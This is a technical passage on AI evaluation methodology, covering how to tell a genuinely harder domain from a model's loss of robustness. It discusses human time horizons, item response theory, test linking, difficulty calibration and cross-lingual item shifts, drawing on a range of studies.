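Even when people do well on an altered task and a model does poorly, researchers can disagree about what the model has failed at. In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees "abcd" change to "abce" and has to change "ijkl" in the same way. Taylor Webb and colleagues had reported that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, did about as well as people on such problems. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then gave people and GPT models the same kind of problem in alphabets with the letters reordered. The prompt showed the whole alphabet, in which "k" might follow "d". People's scores held up but the models' scores fell, which Lewis and Mitchell took as evidence that the models' skill at analogies doesn't generalize well.

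Webb and colleagues replied that the altered task requires a separate skill. To continue a sequence in an unfamiliar alphabet, a solver has to find each letter's position and count from there, and language models of the time were bad at counting. They also reported that GPT-4 did much better when it could write and run code to count.

Lewis and Mitchell's data support the claim that these models, working without tools, failed to carry over their performance to a task that people handle well, but the data don't show which step failed. The reply supports the narrower claim that GPT-4 could often find the right rule but then failed to apply it. The drop is a loss either way for someone who needs correct answers from the model alone, but a drop caused by counting is weak evidence about whether the model can reason by analogy. Human scores can't show whether counting caused the drop, because people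 count a few places along a line of letters so easily that it hardly affects their results. A separate test of the models' counting in the same alphabets would help more.

### Human time as a common unit

A model's scores on software repairs and tax returns are hard to compare because the two have no items in common, but both kinds of task can be measured by how long they take people. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, uses human completion time to define a model's time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The human times are for people who know the field but haven't seen the particular task. The 170 tasks behind METR's original results range from single steps on a computer to research problems in machine learning.

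Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours in software and ten minutes in accounting. If it fails more often on hour-long accounting tasks than on hour-long software tasks, task length can't be the reason. Relative to people, the model is worse at accounting than at software. METR made such comparisons in July 2025 and found much shorter horizons for operating a computer through its screen than for software or mathematics.

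A model's time horizon can be shorter in a new domain without any loss of robustness. People find a button on a screen at a glance because human vision is very good, but the task might still be hard for a model trained on millions of screens. The time people take reflects tedium as well as difficulty. Copying 500 records and finding one subtle error may each take a person three hours, but the copying would be trivial for a program that copies reliably.

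Measured times are also scarce for long tasks, because measuring them means paying skilled people for days of work. In January 2026, METR's suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, of which only 5 had measured human times and the other 26 had estimates. Times for a new domain are often estimates too, so the horizon in that domain can be too long or too short simply because someone misjudged how quickly people work.

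Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, try to avoid the need for new human measurements. They collected the successes and failures of many models on several benchmarks and used item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of tasks and the ability of models together. For METR's 170 tasks they then fitted a straight line:

logarithm of human time = slope × estimated difficulty + constant

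The line had an R² of 0.81, and each extra unit of difficulty multiplied human time by about 2.26. The same equation predicts the time for a task that nobody has timed from its estimated difficulty.

They checked the predictions on two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, predicted times rose with the rough time categories that human reviewers had assigned. On Cybench, a set of computer security challenges from competitions, 92.3% of predictions were between half and twice the time the first person or team took to solve the challenge. That check left out every challenge that no model had solved, so it doesn't show how accurate the predictions are for the hardest ones. The R² was also only 0.45. METR's tasks take anywhere from seconds to many hours, and a line can fit well over such a wide range even if it poorly predicts which of two one-hour tasks is harder.

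On GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations, the most common predicted times were about 4 to 15 minutes. These seem short for tasks that experienced professionals designed to resemble their real work. The grading may be partly responsible, since a language model graded the results without seeing any expert's solution. If the grading was too lenient, the tasks would look easier than they are, and the predicted times would be too short.

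Because BRIDGE estimates difficulty from models' scores alone, a loss of robustness shared by all models would raise its predicted human times, just as a harder domain would. Timing people on the tasks could reveal this. Suppose people take 30 minutes on a typical task in the new domain, but BRIDGE predicts 68. The domain is then about one unit harder for the models than its human times would suggest, since each unit multiplies the predicted time by 2.26. The gap could come from a shared loss of robustness, or from something in the domain that is hard for models but not for people. Liu and colleagues don't use BRIDGE this way, but even a few dozen timed tasks would make it possible.

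### Do people and models find the same items hard?

Human difficulty predicts model difficulty better across large groups of items than for single items. In 2024, Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models made more mistakes on tasks people expected to be harder but also made mistakes on easy ones, so users could not fully trust them at any level of difficulty. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the result is better treated as evidence about earlier models than about current ones.

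*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* compared five people with 72 models on 2,000 images. All five people misclassified the same 10 images, nine of which showed dogs and one a monkey. All 72 models misclassified 27 images, 19 of which showed objects. Two images were on both lists, more than the 0.1 or so we would expect if human and machine errors were unrelated, but most of the images on each list were not on the other. A new domain with more unusual objects and fewer dogs could therefore be easier for people and harder for models.

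Huang, Ojha and colleagues (2025) report closer agreement in *Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?*. They generated 36,000 images in groups of three, such as a dog in full view, one partly hidden and one mostly hidden. A model's answers fit the expected order if it never gets a harder image in a group right while getting an easier one wrong. Most models' answers fit this order in about 80% to 90% of the groups.

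This result is weaker evidence than it seems. A model that gets 90% of the easy images right, 80% of the medium ones and 50% of the hard ones would fit the expected order 82% of the time, even with no connection between its answers within a group. The result therefore shows that models do worse on average as images get harder, which is what a comparison of whole domains needs, but it is weak evidence about individual images. The difficulty levels also came from descriptions written by GPT-4, not from measurements of how hard the images were for people.

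Testers could save a lot of money if language models could accurately estimate how hard an item is for people. Two studies from 2026 compared such estimates with results from real exams. They did not test whether the models themselves failed on the harder items.

Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, asked models to rate reading and writing questions from a college admissions test as easy, medium or hard. Without examples, GPT-5 rated none of the hard questions as hard. The newer GPT-5.4 recognized only 4.6% of them, while the older GPT-4.1 recognized 43%. Wang and colleagues suspect a curse of knowledge, in which a more capable model finds the questions so easy that it can't identify what students struggle with. GPT-5's ratings still reflected some differences in difficulty, since it rated every easy question as easy but only 57% of the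 hard ones as easy. Asking it to answer as a weak student improved its ratings, though they remained far from accurate.

Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026), in *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, had ten models rate the difficulty of 1,031 questions from Brazil's national high-school exam on a scale from 1 to 10, and compared the ratings with official figures based on students' answers. When each model used its best prompt, the highest rank correlation was 0.37. Every model underestimated the questions' difficulty on average, OpenAI's o3 by about 3 points. Giving every question the average difficulty would have produced a smaller typical error than any model's ratings did.

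The error in a model's difficulty ratings depends on the domain, so a tester can't use a few human results to work out one correction for every question. In the Brazilian exam, the largest underestimates of difficulty were mostly in mathematics and natural sciences, while large overestimates were disproportionately common among the language questions. On the security challenges in *BRIDGE*, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro consistently overestimated how long people would take. A tester who relied on such ratings when moving a system from language questions to mathematics would underestimate how much harder the new questions are, and would mistake part of the drop caused by difficulty for a loss of robustness.

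## Item difficulty estimated from many models' answers

Collecting human results is expensive, and models often fail on items that people find easy. Testers can instead use many models' answers to estimate how hard each item is. The standard tool is item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing that puts each item's difficulty and each AI model's ability on one scale. Testers can then check whether a system does worse in a new domain on items of the same difficulty, which average scores don't show.

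### From a response matrix to difficulties

The data form a table known as the response matrix. Each row is a model, each column is an item, and each cell contains a 1 for a correct answer or a 0 for a wrong one. The simplest IRT model, the one-parameter or Rasch model, explains the whole table with one number per row and one per column:

log-odds of a correct answer = θ − b

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of solving an item with a difficulty of 0, a 50% chance at a difficulty of 1 and a 27% chance at a difficulty of 2.

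A computer estimates every ability θ and difficulty b together. It starts with a guess for each and calculates the chance of success in every cell. If a model solved more items than those chances add up to, the computer raises the model's estimated ability. If fewer models solved an item than expected, it raises the item's estimated difficulty. It repeats these steps until the expected totals match the real ones for every row and column. The analyst also has to choose a zero point, for instance by setting the average difficulty to zero.

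When every AI model has answered every item, the one-parameter model ranks them exactly as their raw scores do. It is more useful when they have answered different items, because a low score may then reflect either a weak AI model or hard items. In the following invented example, all items within a test are equally hard, and the older test's difficulty is set to 0.

| Model | Older test | Newer test | Estimated ability |
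|---|---|---|---|
| K | 88% | 62% | 2.0 |
| L | 73% | 38% | 1.0 |
| M | not tested | 50% | 1.5 |
| N | 50% | not tested | 0.0 |

K and L took both tests, and each scored 1.5 lower in log-odds on the newer one. If neither lost any ability between the tests, the newer test is 1.5 harder. M and N have the same raw score, but M got it on the newer test, so M's estimated ability is 1.5 higher than N's. The fitted model predicts that M would score 82% on the older test.

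Gaps in the response matrix are common. In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) analysed 53 combinations of AI model and thinking level on 820 problems. At its highest thinking level, GPT-5.4 failed to return a usable answer in 2.3% of attempts. Counting these failures as wrong put it below GPT-5.4 at the next lower level, while treating them as missing put it above. Treating them as missing is reasonable if the failures were purely technical, as Patel and colleagues believe. But if a model runs out of time because it can't solve the problem, treating the answer as missing overstates the model's ability.

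### Discrimination and guessing

The one-parameter model assumes that all items separate strong models from weak ones equally well. The two-parameter model drops this assumption by giving each item a discrimination, a:

log-odds of a correct answer = a × (θ − b)

A model whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty has a 62% chance of solving it if the item's discrimination, a, is 0.5, and an 88% chance if a is 2. For a model one unit below, the chances are 38% and 12%. An answer to an item with the higher a therefore gives much more information about the model's ability.

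The three-parameter model also allows for lucky guesses. Each item gets a floor, c, which is the chance that even a very weak model answers correctly:

chance of a correct answer = c + (1 − c) × chance under the two-parameter model

With a floor of 0.25 and a discrimination of 1, a model one unit below the item's difficulty has a 45% chance of answering correctly, compared with 27% without the floor.

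Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, fitted this three-parameter model to the answers of more than 3,000 language models. Two of the language models scored 83.3% on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, but their estimated abilities were 1.2 and 0.6. The first had done better on the harder items, which were also more discriminating. The one-parameter model would have given both the same estimated ability, because its estimates depend only on the number of correct answers.

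More parameters don't always improve the estimates. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, also tried a four-parameter model, in which even the best system may have less than a 100% chance of success on an item. It placed questions that no AI system had answered correctly near the middle of the difficulty scale, because the same failures can be explained by a very hard item or by one of medium difficulty with a very low ceiling on the chance of success. They went back to the one-parameter model, which avoids this ambiguity but can't allow for guessing.

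### Linking two tests

When analysts estimate item difficulties separately for two tests, a difficulty of 1 on the first test doesn't mean the same as a difficulty of 1 on the second, because each scale has its own zero point and possibly its own unit. Putting both tests on one scale is called linking, and it requires anchors, which can be items that appear in both tests or models that took both.

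When two scales share items, the analyst compares those items' difficulties on each scale. If the shared items average 0.4 on the first scale and 1.0 on the second, and both scales use the same units, the analyst subtracts 0.6 from every difficulty and ability on the second scale.

Li and colleagues used models as the anchors. Fitting thousands of items at once would have taken too long, so they divided each benchmark into subsets of at least 100 items and fitted these separately. HellaSwag, a test in which models choose the best continuation of a passage, needed 50 subsets. Since every model had answered every item, its ability could serve as a fixed point for all the subsets. The researchers matched the average and the spread of the models' abilities:

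difficulty on scale 1 = A × difficulty on scale 2 + B

In an invented example, the models' abilities have an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.0 on scale 1, and an average of −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.8 on scale 2. A is the ratio of the standard deviations, 1.0 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25. B is the constant that makes the averages agree, 0.2 − 1.25 × (−0.3) = 0.575. An item with a difficulty of 0.5 on scale 2 therefore has a difficulty of 1.25 × 0.5 + 0.575 = 1.2 on scale 1.

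Linking through models assumes that each model's ability is the same on both tests. Li and colleagues can safely assume this because their subsets are parts of the same benchmark. The assumption isn't safe when the second test comes from a new domain, because the tester is trying to find out whether the models kept their ability there. In the example with K and L, the newer test looks 1.5 harder whether its items are harder or both models lost 1.5 in robustness. This kind of linking can still show which model lost more than the others.

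Linking through shared items can avoid this problem because it allows the models' abilities to differ between domains. But the shared items have to be equally hard in both domains, and few items can appear unchanged in two. For example, a question about kidneys can't be part of a test on contract law. Translated questions are the most obvious candidates, though translation can change their difficulty.

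### Comparing success at equal difficulty

Once the items of two tests are on one difficulty scale, a tester can plot the share of items a system solves at each difficulty. If this success curve is the same for both tests, any difference in the system's average score comes from the proportions of easy and hard items. If the curve is lower in the new domain, the system does worse there on items estimated to be equally hard, which suggests a loss of robustness.

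*Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty* (Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2023) uses success curves to study adversarial benchmarks. Developers make these benchmarks harder on purpose, often by adding items that existing systems get wrong, and then use them for both training and testing. A new model's average score therefore combines two opposing effects. The test contains more hard items, which lowers the score, but the training data does too, which may make the model better at hard items, though perhaps worse at easy ones.

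Mehrbakhsh and colleagues separate them by writing the average as a sum over levels of difficulty:

average score = sum of (share of items at a level × success rate at that level)

A model that solves 95% of easy items and 60% of hard ones will average 88% on a test in which a fifth of the items are hard. If three fifths are hard, it will average 74%, although it is no worse at either kind. Given its success rate on each kind, we can calculate its average score for any mix of easy and hard items, including the mix in the original test.

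They tried this on three sets of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothes) and CIFAR-10 (everyday objects). They measured each image's difficulty by its average error rate across an existing collection of models, and divided these error rates into five levels. This is simpler than IRT but works in the same way here. They then built harder versions of each dataset. In the simplest version, half of the images were an ordinary sample and half were the hardest of the remaining images. They trained two networks on each version, a convolutional network (a type well suited to images) and a simpler one.

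The table shows accuracy for two of the datasets. The estimates in the fourth column come only from the success curve on the harder test.

| Dataset and network | Trained and tested on the original | Trained and tested on the harder version | Trained on the harder version, estimated score on the original | Trained on the harder version, real score on the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 77.1% | 69.1% | 76.4% | 76.7% |
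| CIFAR-10, simpler | 43.2% | 26.6% | 33.6% | 33.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 90.3% | 80.2% | 90.1% | 90.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, simpler | 78.3% | 57.3% | 74.3% | 75.1% |

The estimates are within a point of the real scores in all four rows. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network's accuracy was 8 points lower with the harder version. Nearly all of that drop came from the harder test, because that network scored almost as well as the original network on the original images. The simpler network's accuracy was 16.6 points lower. About 7 of those points came from the harder test, and the other 9 or so were lost because the different training data made the network worse.

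The success curves show that networks trained on the harder versions generally did worse than the original network on the easiest three or four difficulty levels and better on the hardest one or two. The gains on hard images were too small to make up for the larger number of hard images in the test, so they did not show up in the average score.

The method requires images at a given difficulty level to be of the same kind in both tests. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues met this condition by drawing the hard images from the original collection. When they also took the same number of hard images from every class, the mix of classes at each level changed and the estimates got worse. For the simpler network on Fashion-MNIST, the estimate was 78.8% and the real score was 75.0%. They warn that the original score can't be recovered if someone has constructed the hard items in a special way whose effect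 can't be reversed.

A new domain usually breaks this condition, since a moderately hard question about tax is a different kind of item from a moderately hard question about chemistry. A tester can then use the calculation to test for a loss of robustness, by predicting the target domain's score from the source domain's success curve and comparing the prediction with the real score. If the real score is lower, the mix of difficulties doesn't fully explain the drop, provided that the difficulty estimates for the new domain are right.

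### Training on one level of difficulty

A change in difficulty can itself be a domain shift. A company may have only easy examples to train on, perhaps because experts can't label harder ones reliably, and will want to know whether the system can handle harder cases. Earlier studies disagree. Some found that training on easy items prepares a system for hard items nearly as well as training on hard ones does, while others found that hard items make the best training data even for easy tests.

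Kordi and colleagues suspected that part of the disagreement came from relying on human judgments of difficulty. They collected the existing results of 4,354 to 5,870 language models on each of six tests: ARC (school science), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), BBH (assorted reasoning tasks) and MuSR (reasoning about long stories). They fitted a one-parameter model to each test's results to estimate the difficulty of its items, then divided the items into ten equal groups from easiest to hardest. They fine-tuned seven language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on one group at a time, tested each on the other nine groups, and compared the results with the model's score before fine-tuning.

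Models improved most on groups of questions close in difficulty to the group they had trained on, and the benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. On MMLU-Pro, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest group did well on the neighbouring easy groups, but its results fell quickly from the middle of the difficulty scale upwards. On BBH, training on the hardest groups made the model worse at easy questions than it was without fine-tuning. The pattern did not hold on ARC, where training on any group changed little, or on GSM8K, where Qwen models benefited moderately across levels and Llama models mostly didn't.

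These results separate difficulty from a failure to transfer because they compare differently trained models on the same items. If a model trained on the ninth group does better on the tenth than a model trained on the first, the tenth group's difficulty can't be the reason for the gap. The comparison resembles the target drop, except that the best available reference is a model trained on a neighbouring group, because Kordi and colleagues left out the scores of models tested on their own training group, whose answers those models had already seen.

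However, the groups may differ in more than difficulty. BBH consists of many unlike tasks, so its hardest and easiest groups may contain mostly different tasks, and a failure to transfer between them could be due to the change of task rather than difficulty. In MATH, the groups may also differ in the solutions used for training. Fine-tuning on the published solutions made every model worse, so the researchers replaced them with correct solutions written by the models themselves wherever they could get one. That was presumably easier for the easier problems, so the hard groups probably kept more of the published solutions.

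The researchers also compared their difficulty estimates with human measures such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of steps in a solution. Most correlations were weak. The number of steps had a rank correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models on GSM8K but −0.08 on MATH. The MATH figure is less surprising because the study used only problems from that test's hardest level, which leaves less variation to explain.

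The disagreements include a third-grade question about a rolling ball pushed in the direction it is already moving, which was in the hardest tenth of ARC. A high-school question about the minimum sample for an opinion poll was in the hardest tenth of MMLU-Pro. The usual formula gives 1,536.64 people, and the answer options include both 1,536 and 1,537, so models may fail this question because of rounding rather than the statistics. Difficulty estimated from answers reflects every reason models fail, including confusing options and wrong answer keys. Kordi and colleagues looked for mislabelled items in the hardest groups and found few. GSM8K had five, less than 4% of its hardest group.

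### Local knowledge in two languages

A model may do worse on questions about Greek history in Greek than on the same questions in English, perhaps because it is less able to retrieve the facts in Greek or because it understands Greek less well. *The Masked Advantage*, in which Zhang and colleagues compared about 80 models in English and 13 other languages, tries to separate these explanations by subtracting one difference from another.

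For each of the 13 locales, the researchers used two sets of questions and asked both in English and in the local language. The culture-agnostic questions need no local knowledge. There were 2,058 of them in every language, from a collection named Global-MMLU. The culture-specific questions came from local exams and regional tests, and native speakers kept only those that required local knowledge. Their number ranged from 73 in Japanese to 1,000 in Chinese, Hindi and Korean. Zhang and colleagues then fitted a one-parameter model in which each AI model has a separate ability for each combination of question set and language, and calculated three gaps:

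proficiency gap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on culture-agnostic questions
local gap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on culture-specific questions
knowledge gap = local gap − proficiency gap

Each of the first two gaps compares the same questions in two languages, so question difficulty cancels out. Subtracting the proficiency gap is meant to remove the effect of a model understanding one language less well than the other. A positive knowledge gap would then mean that a model can retrieve local knowledge more easily in the local language.

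The table gives the average gaps in log-odds, with the languages grouped by how much text and other data is available in them.

| Languages, from least to most data | Proficiency gap | Local gap | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | 0.22 | 0.77 |

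The 0.79 shortfall mentioned earlier is the average proficiency gap. Results for the local gap were mixed, but the knowledge gap was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have better access to local knowledge in the local language, but that their weaker proficiency in that language usually hides this advantage. On this interpretation, a low score on Greek questions about Greece is mainly due to weak Greek, which more training in the language could fix.

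The design has a weakness in how the questions were translated. The culture-agnostic questions were originally in English, so their local versions are translations. The culture-specific questions were originally in the local language, so their English versions are translations. A bad translation makes a question harder for any reader. Damage to the first set lowers the proficiency gap and damage to the second raises the local gap, and both make the knowledge gap larger:

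measured knowledge gap = real knowledge gap + damage from translating out of English + damage from translating into English

If translation made questions 0.35 harder in each direction, the measured gap would be 0.70 even without any real advantage, which is about the gap measured in two of the four groups of languages. A 0.35 increase in difficulty would lower a score of 70% to about 62%.

Zhang and colleagues checked the translations in one of the two directions. Claude Sonnet 4 translated the culture-specific questions into English, and native speakers rated each translation as poor, acceptable or good. They rated between 0% (Telugu) and 7% (Nepali) as poor, and the researchers kept only those rated good. This should have removed most of the serious translation errors in that direction. For the culture-agnostic questions, the researchers relied on existing translations in Global-MMLU,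 which they describe as high quality.

The results for Chinese and French hold even if those unchecked translations were poor. In Chinese, the proficiency gap was −0.44 and the local gap was +0.48. If bad translations caused the whole proficiency gap, and the models were really as good at Chinese as at English, the knowledge gap would still be 0.48, down from 0.92. The French knowledge gap would likewise shrink from 0.79 to 0.42. In most other languages, however, the local gap was negative or close to zero, so the conclusion depends on how much of the proficiency gap came from weaker proficiency rather than bad translations.

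Contamination could bias the result in the same direction as translation. Many of these tests are public, so models may have seen the original English versions of the culture-agnostic questions and the original local versions of the culture-specific ones. They are less likely to have seen the translations, especially the new English ones. This would raise scores in English on the first set and in the local language on the second.

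The one-parameter model can also exaggerate the knowledge gap. If the culture-specific questions discriminate less between strong and weak models, or if scores on them are closer to chance, the same loss of proficiency produces a smaller log-odds gap on those questions. Subtracting the full proficiency gap then removes too much. Neither effect can turn a negative local gap into a positive one, which is another reason to trust the Chinese and French results more than the others.

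Comparisons between models, like the earlier one with AceGPT-v2, avoid some of these problems. The six models built in China had a knowledge gap in Chinese 0.70 larger than other models did. The difference was 0.60 in Arabic for the two models from the United Arab Emirates, and 0.30 in French for the three models from France. These differences are better evidence that access to knowledge varies with training, though each comes from only a few models. Chinese developers may also have trained on more Chinese exam questions, including some in the test.

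A better-balanced design would also take the culture-agnostic questions, such as those on physics or algebra, from local exams and translate them into English. Both sets would then have been translated in the same direction, and any damage common to both would cancel in the subtraction.

### Difficulty that includes shared failures

All these methods estimate difficulty, or assume something about it, without a measure that is independent of the models' answers. This makes the reasoning circular when every model fails for the same reason. Most language models learn from similar text, so they may all lack the vocabulary of a new domain. They will then do badly on its items, and the IRT analysis will give those items high difficulties. A tester who compares success at equal difficulty will find no loss of robustness, because the difficulty estimates already include it. Scores alone can't reveal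 a loss that all the models share, and the human times that BRIDGE predicts have the same problem.

Kordi and colleagues estimated difficulty again using a random quarter of their models, and the order of the items hardly changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.998. The estimates therefore don't depend on which of these models are included. But this doesn't show whether the same items would be hard for a system trained on the target domain, and adding more models of the same kind wouldn't show that either.

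Analysts can reduce the circularity by choosing reference models that have trained extensively in the target domain, if any are available. Their answers give a better idea of how hard the items are for a system that has learned from that domain. For adversarial benchmarks, Mehrbakhsh and colleagues similarly recommend estimating difficulty only with models built using techniques that existed before the benchmark started to change in response to new systems.

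### Rating what a task demands

Another way to avoid the circularity is to rate each item by what it requires instead of by which models solve it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) does this with a test collection named ADeLe (annotated demand levels). The project's website, *ADeLe v1.0* (Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence), lists 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, with each item rated on 18 scales. The scales cover knowledge and mental operations such as reasoning, and language models rate the items using a written rubric for each scale.

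*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), a later study that uses the same ratings, describes an item's demands as the requirements a fully competent solver must satisfy to answer correctly. In IRT, by contrast, an item's difficulty depends on which solvers the analyst has. The *ADELE technical blog*, a note by the team behind the method, presents defining abilities in advance as an alternative to discovering them from test results.

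Researchers evaluate a model by running it on the collection and relating its successes and failures to the items' demands. They can then train a predictor, called an assessor, to estimate the model's chance of success on a new item from that item's demands. According to Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance*, the approach predicts how models will perform on unfamiliar tasks and helps explain the result. Microsoft took part in the research, so this is the developers' own assessment, although *Nature* published a version of the study in 2026.

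Successful predictions on new tasks would be useful evidence about robustness. Suppose an assessor trained only on the source domain predicts a target score of 75% for the system that fell from 90% to 75%. The system's success then depends on the rated demands in the same way in both domains, and more demanding items would explain the drop. If the assessor predicts 83% instead, the 8-point shortfall may reflect a loss of robustness. Unlike IRT difficulties, the prediction doesn't change if all the other models fail in the target domain too.

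For this purpose, the assessor has to predict the average accurately. An assessor can distinguish the items a system will solve from those it won't and still overestimate the chance of success on every item by the same amount, so a tester should compare the predicted and actual averages as well as check accuracy on individual items. Training the assessor on results from the target domain would reintroduce the circularity, because its predictions would then account for the system's failures there.

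The ratings are a weaker point because language models produce them, and the results from the Brazilian and American exams showed that these models can be poor judges of how hard questions are for people. Rating one specific demand with a rubric is probably easier than guessing overall difficulty. But models that don't understand a new domain well may underestimate what its items demand, and the tester would then mistake harder items for a loss of robustness. Demands that none of the 18 scales covers would lead to the same mistake.

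The scales for knowledge cause a different problem, because they can make a loss of robustness look like the result of a demanding item. For example, a harm detector might not understand the request about "haircuts" in finance. A rater could reasonably say that the request demands specialist financial knowledge, and an assessor would then predict a low chance of success for a detector with little of that knowledge. But a detector trained on finance would know the word, so the failure is a loss of robustness as defined here. A tester can deal with this by making two predictions, one from all the demands and one with the knowledge ratings kept at levels typical of the source domain. The difference between them shows how much of the expected drop comes from knowledge that training in the target domain might supply.

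## When difficulty calibration holds and when it fails

Difficulty calibration uses the answers of many models to estimate how hard each test item is. If the estimates for a new domain are too high, the tester will mistake a loss of robustness for difficulty, and if they are too low, a robust system will seem to have lost ability. The tester's conclusion therefore depends on five assumptions behind the estimates.

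| Assumption | How to test it | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Items keep their relative difficulty across domains and groups of models | Look for differential item functioning (DIF) | Anchors that became harder make the loss look too large, and anchors that became easier make it look too small |
| One ability, or a known few, explains the answers | Check whether adding abilities predicts hidden answers better | If all the models lack a second ability, its absence counts as difficulty and the loss looks too small |
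| Answers are independent at a given ability | Check whether the errors left over after fitting are correlated | Margins of error are too narrow, so chance differences look real |
| The calibrating models resemble the model under test | Repeat the calibration with other models, and check whether the tested model's pattern of answers is plausible | A weakness that the calibrating models share makes the loss look too small. If they have seen the target items, the loss looks too large |
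| The items are sound | Ask experts to review them, starting with those that strong models fail | Defects in the target look like difficulty if the estimates come from models' answers, and like a loss if they come from human ratings |

### Translated items that change difficulty

Translated tests are convenient for checking the first assumption because the same questions appear in every language. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave two such tests to about 100 language models. The tests were MGSM, which contains 250 arithmetic word problems in 11 languages, and a set of 400 academic questions from Global MMLU in seven languages. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest models.

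The researchers estimated the items' properties separately in each language. Difficulty was the most stable across languages, with an average rank correlation of 0.50 on MGSM and 0.52 on Global MMLU. The correlation was about 0.35 for the guessing floor and 0.10 for discrimination. Noise from having too few models can't fully explain the low correlation for discrimination, because estimates from two separate halves of the models correlated at 0.61 within the same language on MGSM.

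Agreement on difficulty was higher between some languages than others. On MGSM, the correlation was 0.72 between German and Russian but 0.19 between French and Telugu. To check that related languages weren't inflating the results, Dhar and colleagues removed all the Indo-European ones. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across all languages at once, then rose slightly, and they concluded that there was no such inflation. But W also tends to rise when fewer languages remain. For m languages, it converts to the average correlation between pairs as follows:

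average correlation = (m × W − 1) ÷ (m − 1)

On MGSM, the average correlation fell from 0.50 with 11 languages to 0.45 with five, although W rose from 0.544 to 0.560. On Global MMLU, the average correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.41. Related languages therefore account for some of the agreement, but not most of it.

Correlations of about 0.5 leave room for many individual items to shift. Dhar and colleagues looked for these with an anchor procedure:

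1. Rank the items by difficulty in each language, and calculate how much each item's rank varies between languages.
2. Use the quarter of items with the most stable ranks as anchors. On MGSM, these were 63 of the 250 items.
3. Move each language's scale until the anchors have the same average difficulty as in English.
4. Compare each remaining item's difficulty with its difficulty in English, and test whether chance could explain the difference.

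Suppose the anchors have an average difficulty of −0.3 in English and 0.9 in Swahili. The analyst subtracts the difference, 1.2, from every Swahili difficulty. An item with a difficulty of 0.5 in English and 2.4 in Swahili then has an adjusted Swahili difficulty of 1.2, so it is 0.7 harder in Swahili relative to the anchors.

Of the items tested this way, 48.3% on MGSM and 31.8% on Global MMLU showed DIF relative to English. The average shift, ignoring its direction, was 1.14 log-odds on MGSM and 1.50 on Global MMLU. A shift of 1.14 would change a 50% chance of success to 76% or 24%.

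These percentages exclude the anchors. If none of the anchors shifted, items with DIF make up about 36% of MGSM and 24% of Global MMLU. The average shift also includes noise. With 102 models, chance alone would produce an average shift of about 0.2 for an item that half of them solve, and about 0.5 for one that 95% solve. Noise of this size could exaggerate the results but is too small to explain them.

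Swahili has a large effect on the Global MMLU average because 69% of its tested items showed DIF, compared with 21% to 27% in each of the other five languages. Poor translation may not be the only reason for the high rate. Small models that barely understand Swahili will often guess on easy and hard questions alike, which makes the easy ones relatively harder and the hard ones relatively easier.

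The procedure's weak point is that it uses the same answers to choose anchors and to measure shifts, so some anchors will look stable only by chance. Choosing anchors with half of the models and measuring shifts with the other half would reduce this problem. A stable rank also doesn't guarantee a stable difficulty, since the hardest item on a test can become much harder and still rank as the hardest.

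The procedure would not reveal a shift in difficulty shared by all the items, including the anchors, because the third step removes that shift. It therefore can't show whether the translated test is harder overall. Zhang and colleagues assumed that translation leaves difficulty unchanged when they compared models across languages. The DIF results cast doubt on that assumption for individual items, but they don't show whether it holds on average.

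A small set of anchors is risky when items shift this much. If a tester picked ten anchors at random and they shifted as much as the tested MGSM items, their average would typically be off by about 0.45 log-odds. Model A's drop from 90% to 75% in the earlier example was 1.10 log-odds. If the anchors had become 0.45 log-odds harder, the tester would mistake that added difficulty for lost robustness.

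Subject matter might help in choosing anchors, but the evidence is mixed. Dhar and colleagues recommend science questions as more stable because their difficulty rankings agreed better between languages. Yet DIF was most common in science, technology and mathematics, at 45% of tested items, and least common in the humanities, at 24%. Both findings may hold because the science questions vary more in difficulty, so items can shift a lot without changing the order much.

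Studies of people show a different pattern. *Inference on Generalized Latent Variable Models with High-Dimensional Responses and Covariates* (2026) looked for language-related DIF in PISA, an international school test, and found it more often in reading than in mathematics or science. No language had a consistent advantage. The paper recommends expert review and, where appropriate, retranslation, because detecting DIF in an item doesn't explain what caused it.

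The ranking of AI models often stays the same when the difficulty of individual items shifts. Dhar and colleagues used the one-parameter model to choose the most informative half of the items in one language, then ranked AI models on those items in another. The typical rank correlation with the full test in the second language was 0.95 on MGSM and 0.88 on Global MMLU. When they chose items with the three-parameter model instead, the Global MMLU correlation fell to 0.73.

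### Near-ties between model families

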